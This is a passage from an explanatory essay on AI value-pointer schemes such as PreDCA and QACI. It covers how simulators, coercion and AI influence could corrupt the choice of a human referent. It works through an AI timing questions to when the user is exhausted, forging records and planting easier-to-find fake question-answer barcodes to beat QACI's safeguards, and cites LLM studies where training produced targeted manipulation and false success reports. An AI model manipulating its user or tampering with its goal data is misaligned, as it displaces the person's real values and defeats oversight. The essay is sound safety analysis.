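Wyeth still guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so important moments eventually become rare. An AI that keeps passing through them without interference should slowly conclude that nobody will interfere. One reply is that the simulators can abandon each simulation once its moment has passed and start a new one from the latest real history, so their weight needn't shrink. Even if Wyeth is right, this slow learning would help an AI that makes thousands of decisions much more than a pointer that picks out its human once, at launch.

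### Can a simulator push Alice out?

PreDCA identifies the user by their tight causal loop with the AI. In late 2022, Soto asked Kosoy whether a simulator could build a tighter loop than Alice's. The simulator could pause the simulation, read the AI's latest symbol and change some microscopic detail that the AI observes before the simulated Alice had blinked.

Kosoy answered with the threshold rule, which discards any hypothesis with two users. Soto then asked whether the simulator could bring itself inside the threshold and push Alice outside. The hypothesis would then contain only one user, the simulator, so the rule would not discard it.

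Kosoy said it could not. A simulation has to look like ordinary reality to the AI, or the AI's observations will rule it out. It must therefore compute everything the AI can see, including Alice and the AI responding to each other. This means the simulation has to include her loop, which can't be much slower than the real one.

Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every physical detail, such as what happens inside Alice's brain, so a simulator could slow her down slightly there without contradicting anything the AI had observed. Kosoy replied that a slight delay isn't enough. In the earlier launch, Alice reacted after two seconds and the team had set the limit at 70, so the simulator would have to delay her by another 68 seconds, which the camera would probably reveal.

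Kosoy was more concerned about coarse simulations, which might reproduce what the AI can see of Alice without reproducing enough of her to register as an agent. During her quiet minute at the terminal, the camera and keyboard picked up only 600 bits about her. A simulator could script those bits in advance or generate them with something as simple as a puppet. Alice's agency score in the running example is 20, but a scripted puppet might score close to zero and fall below any sensible minimum. The AI would then find exactly one agent within the threshold, the simulator, and would infer its goal from the simulator's past.

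A script written in advance would fail as soon as the AI displayed something unpredictable and Alice had to react to it. Kosoy wondered whether this might generalize, so that anything able to pass for Alice over a long conversation would have to be an agent with similar goals. If so, coarse simulations would need no special treatment. If not, the definition would have to recognize "coarse-grained agents" as possible users. Kosoy left the question open, saying that answering it probably required more of the mathematics. Until somebody settles it, a short, quiet session at the terminal is the riskiest way to identify Alice, because a simulator has little to imitate.

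Soto also doubted that any procedure could screen out every attack from such a vast space of hypotheses. Kosoy answered that cryptographers also face a vast number of possible attacks, yet they have protocols that resist all of them as long as the protocols' assumptions hold. Soto accepted this. The comparison shows that a general defense is possible in principle, but PreDCA doesn't have a proof of one.

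What Kosoy hopes to prove is an agreement theorem. The model is a 1976 result by the economist Robert Aumann, which says roughly that two people who start with the same beliefs, and who know each other's current opinions, can't agree to disagree. Kosoy's version is a conjecture. It says that two agents will converge on compatible beliefs about the world if:

- they live in the same physical universe;
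- each can see what the other sees;
- neither has a privileged position in that universe;
- they start with similar beliefs;
- and perhaps, they have similar goals.

If the conjecture is true, a simulation detailed enough to fool the AI forever must contain a detailed Alice, and the evidence should make her take the simulation as seriously as the AI does. The AI would then have hypotheses that Alice would also accept, and she would still be the user in all of them.

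The laboratory meets these conditions only partly. The AI has Alice's brain scans and a week of keystrokes, while she sees a screen. Nobody has written down her starting beliefs or checked that they resemble the AI's. The condition about goals may also make the argument circular. The AI is supposed to learn Alice's goals by identifying her correctly, but the conjectured theorem might guarantee this only if the AI already had her goals. Kosoy noted the circularity and hoped to find a way around it. The conjecture also may not cover coarse simulations, since it applies to agents and a puppet may not be one.

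### When a perfect copy says "me"

Even an exact copy of Alice can lead the AI to serve the wrong person if Alice's values refer to herself. "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, words whose meaning depends on who uses them. When the living Alice and her copy both type "cure me first", each is asking for herself to be cured first.

A commenter raised this problem in response to Christiano's 2012 formalization, in which a simulated human sets the goal. If people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people may eventually realize this and direct the AI to value themselves instead of the biological humans outside. The commenter suspected that every proposal to point at human values indirectly had the same problem.

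Suppose Alice gives an outcome 10 points if it greatly benefits her and 2 if it greatly benefits someone very like her. The AI can either cure the living Alice or run a blissful simulated life for the copy:

| | Cure the living Alice | Run the copy's blissful life |
|---|---|---|
| Living Alice's score | 10 | 2 |
| Copy's score | 2 | 10 |

The copy has applied Alice's rule correctly. The equation at the start of the section assumed that V(copy, w) equals V(Alice, w), but that fails here because each of them uses "me" in her values to refer to herself.

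The copy may also change its mind once it understands where it is. Christiano observed that someone who found themselves with an apparently unlimited computer would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation. He expected his own views on the moral importance of hypothetical people to change in that position. The living Alice might never have thought about hypothetical people.

The harm depends on what kind of selfishness Alice has. Matolcsi compares one kind to an extreme nationalism in which people care about others in proportion to their similarity. If Alice is selfish in that way, she and her copy will value each other almost as much as themselves, and using the copy does little harm. The dangerous kind is caring about this particular Alice and not the other one. Matolcsi thinks simulation arguments make this second kind incoherent. That may be right, but plenty of people feel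 it anyway, and a pointer to Alice's actual values would include it.

PreDCA infers Alice's values from her life before the AI existed, so it doesn't have to query a simulated Alice about what she wants. But since its underlying theory doesn't count instances of a program, it may be unable to favor the Alice in the laboratory over a copy running the same program.

A team can at least find out whether Alice favors herself over an exact copy by asking how much of her own comfort she would give up for the copy, and whether her answer would change if she learned that she was the copy. If she does favor herself, the team could tell the simulated Alice to write "the woman who was in the laboratory that week" wherever she would otherwise write "me", but a selfish copy would have a strong reason to ignore that instruction.

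## Checking the person's state: coercion, corruption and manipulation

A pointer can identify the living Alice, put the right boundary around her, and still take its goal from her at a time when her answers don't reflect her values. Suppose a stranger phones Alice on Wednesday night and threatens her sister. On Thursday, Alice answers every question the way the stranger told her to, so a pointer that correctly picks out her and her brain still gets answers the stranger chose.

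How badly this misleads a pointer depends on what the pressure changes:

| What happens | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Someone threatens Alice | The price of saying what she wants |
| Someone lies to her | Her beliefs |
| She works through the night | How carefully she decides |
| She takes a drug or falls ill | How she decides, and sometimes what she wants |
| An AI works on her for months | What she wants |

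A scheme that infers goals from behavior can account for a threat if its model includes the threat. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint doesn't want to be poorer, and a model that includes the gun can explain the handover without attributing that goal to them. QACI makes no such inference and takes the answer as written, so the stranger's wishes would become the AI's goal. The case in the last row is harder for every scheme, because even a complete description of Alice's situation is no longer enough to infer what she wanted before.

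A rule that specifies only Alice's body or brain doesn't distinguish between these cases. The threat leaves nearly every connection between her neurons as it was, so "Alice's brain" fits her equally well on Tuesday and on Thursday. Specifying the moment would add little to the rule's length, because picking one of the 604,800 seconds in a week takes about 20 bits, compared with perhaps 10^14 for a model of her brain. If the rule omits those bits, the moment has to be determined some other way. A preference for short descriptions might select the first second of the recording, because zero is the easiest number to write, even though Alice would have been asleep then if the recording started at midnight.

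### Taking Alice from before the AI existed

PreDCA fixes the date by learning only from Alice's life before the AI existed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes using causal links to find when the AI began to affect her. Kosoy said in an online discussion that even taking the humans apart would not change the AI's goal, because that goal comes from programs that were running before the AI was switched on. Alice would then be protected only by her earlier wish not to be taken apart.

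*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains why dates help. Suppose designers tell an AI to maximize whatever reward function somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The AI can open the envelope, but it can't change what the person wrote. The paper calls this kind of learning uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the goal and the AI's actions can only reveal it. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write the message itself.

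Specifying a date doesn't guarantee that Alice is in a good state on it. Rivals who hear about the project early can threaten or flatter her before the launch. If she had a fever during QACI's chosen week, every rerun of that week would consult her while she was ill. PreDCA depends less on any single day because it looks for the program behind all her behavior. An illness that altered this program a year before launch would be harder to handle, since there would then be two programs to choose from. Kosoy plans to start by modeling a human as one agent, hoping that a person's earlier and later selves cooperate closely enough to count as one. If they don't, the framework may need extending.

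### Burned notebooks and forged diaries

The AI can't visit the past, so it has to work out what Alice was like from surviving evidence, such as photographs, purchases, files and other people's memories. A reader of Soto's summary of PreDCA pointed out that such a scheme could be attacked by erasing or faking that evidence.

Soto answered that the AI would model the whole physical world, including its past, and look at what Alice did in it, rather than just collect traces of her. Erasing or forging evidence would leave its own traces, which a capable enough AI should notice. The reader accepted that there would be traces but asked whether there would be enough, and whether anyone could bound the loss. Blowing up many things at once might destroy more information than anyone could recover from elsewhere.

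Suppose a rival plants 20 diary entries, each four times as likely to come from an Alice who prefers quick results as from one who prefers careful work. Taken at face value, they favor "quick" by 4^20, or about a trillion to one. But suppose the AI assigns a 1% probability to somebody having forged the whole diary to say "quick". An Alice who prefers careful work would then have at least a 1% chance of ending up with such a diary, so the entries can't shift the odds by more than 100 to 1. This limits the damage a forger can do, but the same limit applies when the diary is genuine.

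If most records of Alice are erased, PreDCA relies more on its prior, which favors utility functions with short descriptions. The utility function it infers for her would therefore probably be simpler than the one she had.

An AI that is too weak to reconstruct the past could still be dangerous. Breaking into a computer network and recovering a burned notebook take different skills, and no amount of intelligence can recover information that no longer exists. Soto's other defense overlooks this by assuming that such an AI would be weak in general, and so less dangerous. Soto did allow that PreDCA might become slightly more dangerous if reconstructing the past turned out to be physically impossible. The team can reduce the risk by storing several sealed copies of Alice's records before anyone outside the laboratory knows what they are for.

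### What happens when Alice grows wiser

The other drawback of tying the AI to Alice's values on a fixed date is that she may learn something later. Suppose that at launch she gives no thought to the suffering of laboratory mice, and five years later a friend's arguments change her mind. The AI takes this change into account only if, at launch, she wanted her values to follow good arguments. If she was proud of never changing her mind, the AI will keep acting on a view she has abandoned.

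Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem mathematically. They write θ for everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, and they let the AI's actions change it. Scoring every step by the person's initial state, θ₀, gives:

U = R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + R_θ₀(step 3) + …

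In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wants today may encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would later have questioned. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet although poetry won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. An AI that follows his earlier preferences keeps pushing him to write.

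The poet's case also shows that a fixed date doesn't remove every motive to change someone. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is right that the AI gains nothing by changing its user to get an easier goal, but it may still change the user as a side effect of pursuing its existing goal, or because that goal requires it.

How quickly a dated Alice's values go out of date is partly an empirical question. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 488 of them (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. If 8% of those who still agreed stopped agreeing every 22 months, about 40% of the original group would still agree after 20 years. That is only an extrapolation, and people may be inclined to stand by their own earlier words. The question also covered only how an AI should behave, a small part of what a person values.

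*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences can change significantly over time, and that this affects how well an AI can predict them. Some changes seem to deserve respect, as when people are still forming a view and decide better later. Others may come from people paying less attention to the information in front of them. Choosing a date at which to read someone's values doesn't separate the two kinds of change, so a team that wants to keep the first and discard the second needs a standard for telling them apart.

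### Filtering out the distortions

Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to supply one. It defines a person's rational values as those their decision algorithm would reach by making better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". This looks like what the team needs, since a threat, a fever and a month of flattery all seem to be unrelated distortions.

A commenter asked how anyone could measure a distortion without already knowing the undistorted values. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) raises a general form of this difficulty, which is that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

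Ku replied that the standard comes from people's own higher-order criteria for deciding what to value and how to decide. A change in someone's values counts as legitimate if it comes from satisfying those criteria, and as a distortion if it comes from noise, bias or mere association. So if Alice thinks people should make big decisions sober, the filter discards what she came to want while drunk, but it may keep those wants if she thinks wine makes her honest.

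The commenter then suggested that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that a person's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku answered that the filter doesn't remove everything irrational, and that a criterion that loses out to other criteria is like a reason someone has overruled. A separate requirement, "agential identity", is meant to keep the simulated Alice from becoming a different person while she reflects.

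Another commenter doubted that the deeper criteria settle very much, because people's moral views may depend heavily on the status games they play, and some of those games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku replied that such desires count for little unless people endorse them by the standards they implicitly use when they reflect. Ku thought status games were a bigger problem for Christiano's 2012 scheme, which simulates the whole person, including their biases, in circumstances that might drive the simulation subtly insane.

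Ku's reply answers the charge of circularity, because the filter needs only a way to find the criteria Alice already uses, not an outside list of good values. But it works only while those criteria are intact. If an AI spent a year teaching Alice to trust whatever it recommends, "follow the AI's advice" could become one of her higher-order criteria, and the filter would then let through every change the AI made afterwards. To rule that out, the team has to specify the date from which Alice's criteria are taken, and the obvious choice is one before the AI began to influence her.

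### When the AI chooses the hour

The remaining approach is to keep asking Alice. She can then correct mistakes and change her mind, and nobody has to reconstruct her past. The danger is that the AI has some control over her state when she answers. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways it might use that control, such as asking leading questions, using ambiguous wording, and asking when people are especially tired.

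Consider an AI that can finish either three quick experiments or one careful experiment each night. Only the kind Alice values counts, and whatever she answers becomes the AI's goal. At 9 a.m., rested, she says "careful" 80% of the time. At 11 p.m., exhausted, she says "quick" 70% of the time. Until she answers, the AI gives each kind an even chance of being right. Its expected scores are:

ask at 9 a.m.: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

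ask at 11 p.m.: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4

never ask: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the AI waits until she is exhausted. It would even give up almost a full point to keep her awake. If it could ask only in the morning, it would not ask at all. Armstrong's own example has the same structure. An AI that is unsure whether to value cake or death can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it expects to hear "cake" if it asks. It scores 1 for asking and 1.5 for not asking, so it causes three deaths without asking.

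Armstrong's condition for removing the gain resembles a basic rule of evidence. If you expect a test to make you more confident on average, you should already be more confident. For an AI learning values, the condition is:

expected Pr[u is right | h, after action a] = Pr[u is right | h]

Here u is a possible goal, and the equation must hold for every action a and every fact h. The AI may expect Alice's answer to change its beliefs about the goal, but it can't choose an action that it expects to shift those beliefs in a particular direction.

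To apply this to Alice, treat her rested preference as a fact that the AI is trying to discover, with an 80% chance that it is "careful". Suppose that at night she says "quick" whenever she really prefers quick work, and also 62.5% of the time when she prefers careful work. She still says "quick" 70% of the time, but the AI now knows that the answer is weak evidence. After hearing it, the AI still gives "careful" a 71% chance. The scores become:

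| | Her answer becomes the goal | Her answer is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at 9 a.m. | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ask at 11 p.m. | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Never ask | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The AI now prefers to ask when she is rested, because that is when her answer tells it most.

The balance must hold given every fact h, including which kind of experiment will be easy tonight, or the AI can still gain by asking. Suppose the AI doesn't yet know which kind will be easy, and an exhausted Alice approves whichever is. On average, asking her leaves each kind with a 50% chance of being right, just as before. Yet asking guarantees a score of 3, while not asking gives only 1.5.

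The condition doesn't determine which Alice is authoritative. The equation could hold just as well if the team had declared the 11 p.m. Alice to be the standard. The team still has to name the state it means, and ongoing consultation then becomes a way to gather evidence about that state.

Armstrong didn't know how to build an AI that meets the condition, and offered a cruder substitute, which is to compensate the AI when its goal changes. If the AI expects 3 points from its present goal and 1 from a new goal, it gets 2 extra points when it switches, so it neither resists the switch nor seeks it. However, it also has no reason to maintain the equipment Alice uses to correct it, and it accepts an answer she gives when exhausted as readily as one she gives when rested.

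The 2020 follow-up trained small agents on a grid of 12 squares. An agent could ask either parent whether to become a banker, worth 10 points, or a doctor, worth 1, and it lost 0.1 points with each move. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went straight for the money. It expected to score 4.9 points, but by the correct goal it scored −0.1. An agent whose goal was what its mother would have said under a fixed plan scored 0.9. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that ordinary training can produce the refusal to ask. Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that a process which people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be open to this kind of rigging. That is a strong reason not to let Alice's latest answer simply overwrite the goal.

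### Which Alice should judge?

Carroll and colleagues reached a similar result without any questions being asked. In their example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If each moment is judged by Bob as he is at that moment, the AI breaks even on the second showing and comes out ahead on the third:

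−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts and found flaws in all of them. Five bear directly on Alice:

| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Alice at the start | Her early values become locked in |
| Alice at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Alice at the end | The AI gains even more, because her earlier objections don't count |
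| Alice as she would have been without the AI | The AI can't help her grow beyond that, and may still change her |
| Every Alice who could result, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

These results come from toy models, so they show which incentives can arise but not how often. They also suggest that the team won't find a formula that settles the matter. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can describe either manipulation or welcome help, depending on the situation it is taken to represent.

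### Models that learn whom to flatter

Experiments with language models show that such incentives can shape behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn approval from users simulated by other models. They wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, including therapy-style chats, failed ticket bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and reported failed bookings as successful, because the simulated users rewarded it for this.

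When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Adding safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it began talking users out of booking instead.

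Two percent of a week is less than three and a half hours. A model that can pick out a susceptible person in a crowd might also learn to pick out the hours when Alice is susceptible, though the study did not test this. The study also had no real users and no formal pointer, so the 2% figure is not evidence of how often a consulted human would be exploited.

In November 2026, Zhang, Xie and colleagues showed in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that the outcome depends on whether the model is told what users want. They trained another small model on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people describing a conflict. The community had judged half of these people to be at fault. The untrained model sided with about 34% of those at fault. Every extra ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training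 raised this share by three to four points. When training concealed what users wanted, the model became more lenient with everyone. When users' wishes were stated, it sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

Some test posts included a request for an honest answer, but this gave no measurable protection. Leniency toward people at fault rose by 11 points with the request and 13 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At least with this model, Alice would have gained very little protection by telling the AI in a clear moment, "If I'm wrong, say so."

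### What happens to the people

Experiments with people show that conversations with an AI can change the preferences a pointer is meant to read. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Even brief exchanges with a flattering model left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. In an experiment with 304 people, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers and a moderately confident tone moved people toward the AI's position, while overly confident language could make them less receptive. An AI that consults Alice can therefore influence her by how it asks as well as when it asks. Her mood may also influence the AI, since *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional messages make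 models more sycophantic.

The best evidence on lasting change comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one afterwards, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

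Some of those people may have learned that the AI was better company than they expected, which would be a good reason to change their minds. The study also measured whom people wanted to talk to, not their deepest values. Still, a daily conversation with Alice about what matters to her is the kind that changed people's preferences, so the team can't treat it as a neutral measurement.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such effects directly. It compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the AI with those expected under a baseline, then caps both the change at each step and the running total. On a scale from 0 to 1, a team might allow 0.002 a day and 0.1 overall, so an AI that reached the daily limit every day would reach the overall limit in 50 days. A cap like this would stop a month of intensive persuasion. But good arguments would count toward the limit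 just as flattery would, and enforcing the cap requires estimating what Alice would have come to prefer if the AI had left her alone.

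## Checking whether the AI can become its own referent

When an AI flatters or exhausts Alice, the pointer still consults Alice. An AI might also cut her out altogether, so that the pointer returns the AI's own work under her name. This could happen in four ways:

1. The AI writes the data that the pointer reads.
2. It builds later question-and-answer records that are easier to find than the real ones.
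3. It simulates Alice while reasoning about her, and the selection rule picks the simulation.
4. Its choices logically determine what a hypothetical Alice concludes, even though it never sends her a message.

Any of this could happen without the AI wanting power. It may score higher by steering toward an easier goal, like the AI that waited until Alice was exhausted. It could also displace Alice by accident.

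### Writing the data that the pointer reads

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device that alters the agent's observations before they reach it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by the same Bill Hibbard who proposed the happiness recognizer, sets out their argument. The box is a function d:

o = d(o_e)

The environment sends o_e, and the agent receives o. Suppose the agent earns an average reward of r per step without the box, and the maximum of 1 with it. If P is the probability it gives to the box existing, its expected reward is:

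using the box: at least P

not using it: at most rP + (1 − P)

If r is 0.8, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − 0.8), or about 83%, and it can explore until it is that confident. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau wrote their arguments formally but didn't give complete proofs.

They conclude the same about an agent whose only goal is to predict its observations, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. An agent that seeks knowledge is less likely to use the box because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, it may prefer observations it can't predict to ones that its own code generated. An AI that earns its score by predicting Alice's typing is in the same position as the predicting agent, since her typing becomes very predictable once the AI drafts it.

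*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. In one of its examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. An AI can tamper with a pointer in the same two ways, by rewriting the selection rule or by changing the recorded data, D. Changes to D are harder to notice because the log grows all day anyway. In the tea-or-coffee example, each coffee order multiplied the odds that Alice prefers coffee by 9. If the AI places ten orders from her account and its model credits them to her, the odds reach 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one, and the AI acts on a preference it made up.

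The simplest protection is to copy D into the formula before launch, so that nothing the AI does later can alter it. QACI treats its two observations as fixed strings for this reason among others. But Leake and Persson also consider a version in which code fetches parts of an observation, for instance from the internet, only when the AI asks for them. The AI would never see an entry change. But a page that the code fetches in June may contain text that an AI posted in May. In a random sample of 10,000 webpages from July 2026, one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them, according to Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*

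A team that wants to keep collecting data from Alice needs some other protection. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the value learner's approach described earlier, treating reward as evidence about a hidden utility function. If an agent knows it has rigged its sensor to always report 1, it learns nothing about that function from a reading of 1. Likewise, an AI that knows it placed the coffee orders learns nothing about Alice from them, though it can still mistake another program's orders for hers.

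Another approach, which Chris Olah came up with, is to make the AI ignore its influence through one particular channel. The forum post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalizes it as:

v_d(d′) = average of U(C)

An action drawn from d determines the state of the channel, B. A separate action drawn from d′, together with B, determines the outcome, C. To apply this to Alice, let B be her file. Suppose a forged file would give the AI an easier goal, worth 4 extra points, and forging it takes an hour that the AI could have spent on work worth 1 point:

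| | Genuine file | Forged file |
|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 6 | 10 |
| Spend an hour forging | 5 | 9 |

An ordinary AI compares 6 points with 9 and forges the file. An AI with the new objective compares its actions while holding the file fixed, and working all day scores one point higher in both columns. But the same indifference gives it no reason to protect the file from anyone else. The designers must also list every channel, because if they list the file but forget the camera, the AI can still gain by faking what the camera records.

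### When "human" data comes from a machine

AI-written data can end up under a person's name without any AI planning it. The best measurements of this come from online research, where scientists pay people for answers and sometimes receive ones written by a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarize abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for synthetic text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers used a language model. Language models are good at summarizing, so the estimate is weak evidence about other tasks. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) flagged about 31% of responses in studies run after 2022, using automated detection, which also makes mistakes.

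In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a short survey about drones and privacy. The share who appeared to use AI depended heavily on the platform, ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use, although Xu and Malkin could not confirm any individual case. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

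In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, Guntuku (2026) measured AI use by matching one platform's records with ChatGPT histories donated by weekly users. Of these workers, 68% had used AI on at least one study, but they had used it on only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If all the workers submitted equally often, that 5% used AI on about 13% of their submissions, and the rest used it on about 0.4%. The platform's clients nearly always paid for assisted work, even when the instructions banned AI.

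Guntuku's estimate is the most convincing because it rests on direct observation, though people who donate their histories may be unusual and may also use other chatbots. For a pointer to one person, that person's own usage matters more than the average. If Alice is a heavy user, her files could contain far more machine-written text than a typical worker's.

Cleaning the files afterwards may not work. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested AI agents that imitated a whole respondent, and existing text detectors did little better than chance. The agents still left behavioral traces, and combining these raised the average detection score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.14 over the best existing detector. Pollsters have a similar problem with bogus answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In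 Polls*, found that removing the respondents who give them generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that, of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones, and about six of those 44 had kept them without any special treatment.

In these studies, people chose to use a chatbot, and nobody tested a formal value pointer, so the figures don't measure how often an AI would forge Alice's files. But the studies show that a record can carry a person's name, pass the usual checks and still come from a machine. The team should switch off Alice's writing assistant for the week, or at least log which program produced each character as it appears.

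### Later records that are easier to find

QACI looks for a question stored in the world and then for its answer, so an AI could try to plant both. Leake distinguishes two ways the search can go wrong. In a naive mislocation, the decoder finds something that isn't the question, and inserting a new question there produces garbage. In an adversarial mislocation, some agent has arranged for the search to find its own records. Leake wants QACI to work even if an AI fills almost everything it can reach with fake question-and-answer intervals made as easy to find as possible.

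The AI could easily make such a fake, because it already holds the question and both observations as data. It could print them in order as a mile-long barcode, then build a machine that reads whatever question appears there and prints an answer that gives the highest score to the AI's easiest action. Specifying how to read the barcode might take far fewer bits than specifying how to read a laptop's memory.

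Leake and Persson's first safeguard is the nearest-in-time rule, which should keep the real question whenever one decoder can read both it and a later fake. The rule doesn't cover decoders that can read only the barcode. Later world-states do get less weight, but the reduction is modest. In their sketch of physics, the weight falls with the square of the time elapsed. Suppose the real question appears one day after the first observation and the fake appears a year after it. The fake's weight is lower by a factor of:

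365² = 133,225

Under the definition of simplicity that divides the weight by four for each extra bit, a decoder nine bits shorter gets 4^9 = 262,144 times the weight, which more than makes up for this.

The formula may not have the effect described in the accompanying explanation. Read literally, it compares only world-states that share the same "everything else". The laboratory at launch and the same laboratory a year later differ in countless details, so the formula never compares them, and a fake in exactly the same format as the original keeps its reduced weight instead of dropping to zero. Enough of these fakes could outweigh the real question. An auditor should ask for a corrected formula before relying on this safeguard.

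The second safeguard requires the world-state containing the second observation to lie in the future of the one containing the question. Since the team makes the second observation before launch, this excludes any question that the AI plants afterwards, as long as the search has found the real second observation. The barcode gets around this by including a fake second observation after its fake question. Both fakes are then penalized for being late. If the real second observation also dates from about a day after the first, the combined factor is 365^4, or about 18 billion, which takes 18 bits to overcome, just over two characters of plain text. The AI can use one format for both fakes, and the definition counts the information they share only once.

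The order rule in the published formula also lets the answer appear at any time after the inserted question. Leake's earlier sketch put the question before the answer and the answer before the AI. Suppose Alice receives the new question and answers it the next day, and the team launches an AI in that imagined history too. A year later, that AI writes a different answer to the same question. The nearness rule doesn't choose between the two answers, because the formula applies it to each possible answer separately. The time penalty favors Alice by 133,225 to 1, and nine bits would again cancel it. A deadline for the answer would remove this loophole, but to include one, the formula would have to locate the AI's launch in a history that never happened. Leake and Persson mention tying the search more closely to the AI's action or its running code, though they doubt that this would help much with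 the failures that concern them.

The third safeguard is the signature on the answer. The rule searches for every possible answer, so without a signature almost any stretch of memory might count as one. Leake and Persson make the signature 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes, so a match by chance is practically impossible. An answer that someone wrote before knowing the question can't have the right signature. The signature is a strong defense against naive mislocation, but it does little against the AI, which can compute it like anybody else.

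A decoder could also read unsigned text and add the signature itself. The penalty for running time discourages this, but if the hash takes 2^40 steps, the penalty is only 20 bits. Leake and Persson don't yet have a definition of the hash that checks whether the decoder, the encoder or the AI is computing it, but they hope to find one.

### Simulations inside the AI's own reasoning

An AI that wants to know what Alice would answer may simulate her. The simulation runs on hardware in the world that the selection rule searches, so the rule could select the simulation instead of Alice. Selecting an exact copy does little harm, as long as Alice doesn't favor herself over copies, but an approximation may be a counterfeit that the AI itself has made.

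In QACI, this could happen even if the AI didn't intend to cheat. To work out which answer the formula would accept, the AI might write down 1,000 candidate answers, sign each one and store them beside a model of Alice's laptop. Its memory would then contain a question and 1,000 signed answers. Leake and Persson want to exclude hashes that the AI computes, partly because of this problem.

PreDCA has a better defense. Kosoy's definition determines which programs the world is running without assuming that the AI follows any particular policy. Suppose the AI could either simulate an unusually agreeable Alice or play chess. The hypothesis leaves both possibilities open, so it doesn't imply that the agreeable Alice runs. She would count as running only if the definition added the assumption that the AI chooses to simulate her, which it doesn't. PreDCA therefore doesn't count her as an existing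 agent, so she can't be a precursor.

A simulation that the AI would run under any policy, such as a model of the user built into its startup routine, would pass that test. But a precursor must also have been able to prevent the AI's code from ever running, and a simulation that starts after the AI does could not have done that.

The check doesn't exclude earlier AIs, such as Alice's writing assistant, because their existence doesn't depend on what the new AI does. The missing classifier would have to exclude them, though Kosoy expected designers to have plenty of information about other AIs that would help.

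The consequences of a mistake depend on how closely the earlier AI resembles the new one. If the classifier mistakes an unrelated chess program for the user, the new AI will care about winning at chess. If the classifier picks the model that the team retrained to produce the new AI, the new AI will serve something very like itself. As with the writing assistant, the team should disconnect the old model before the launch, even if it is the system they would most like to use for monitoring.

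### What the hypothetical Alice concludes

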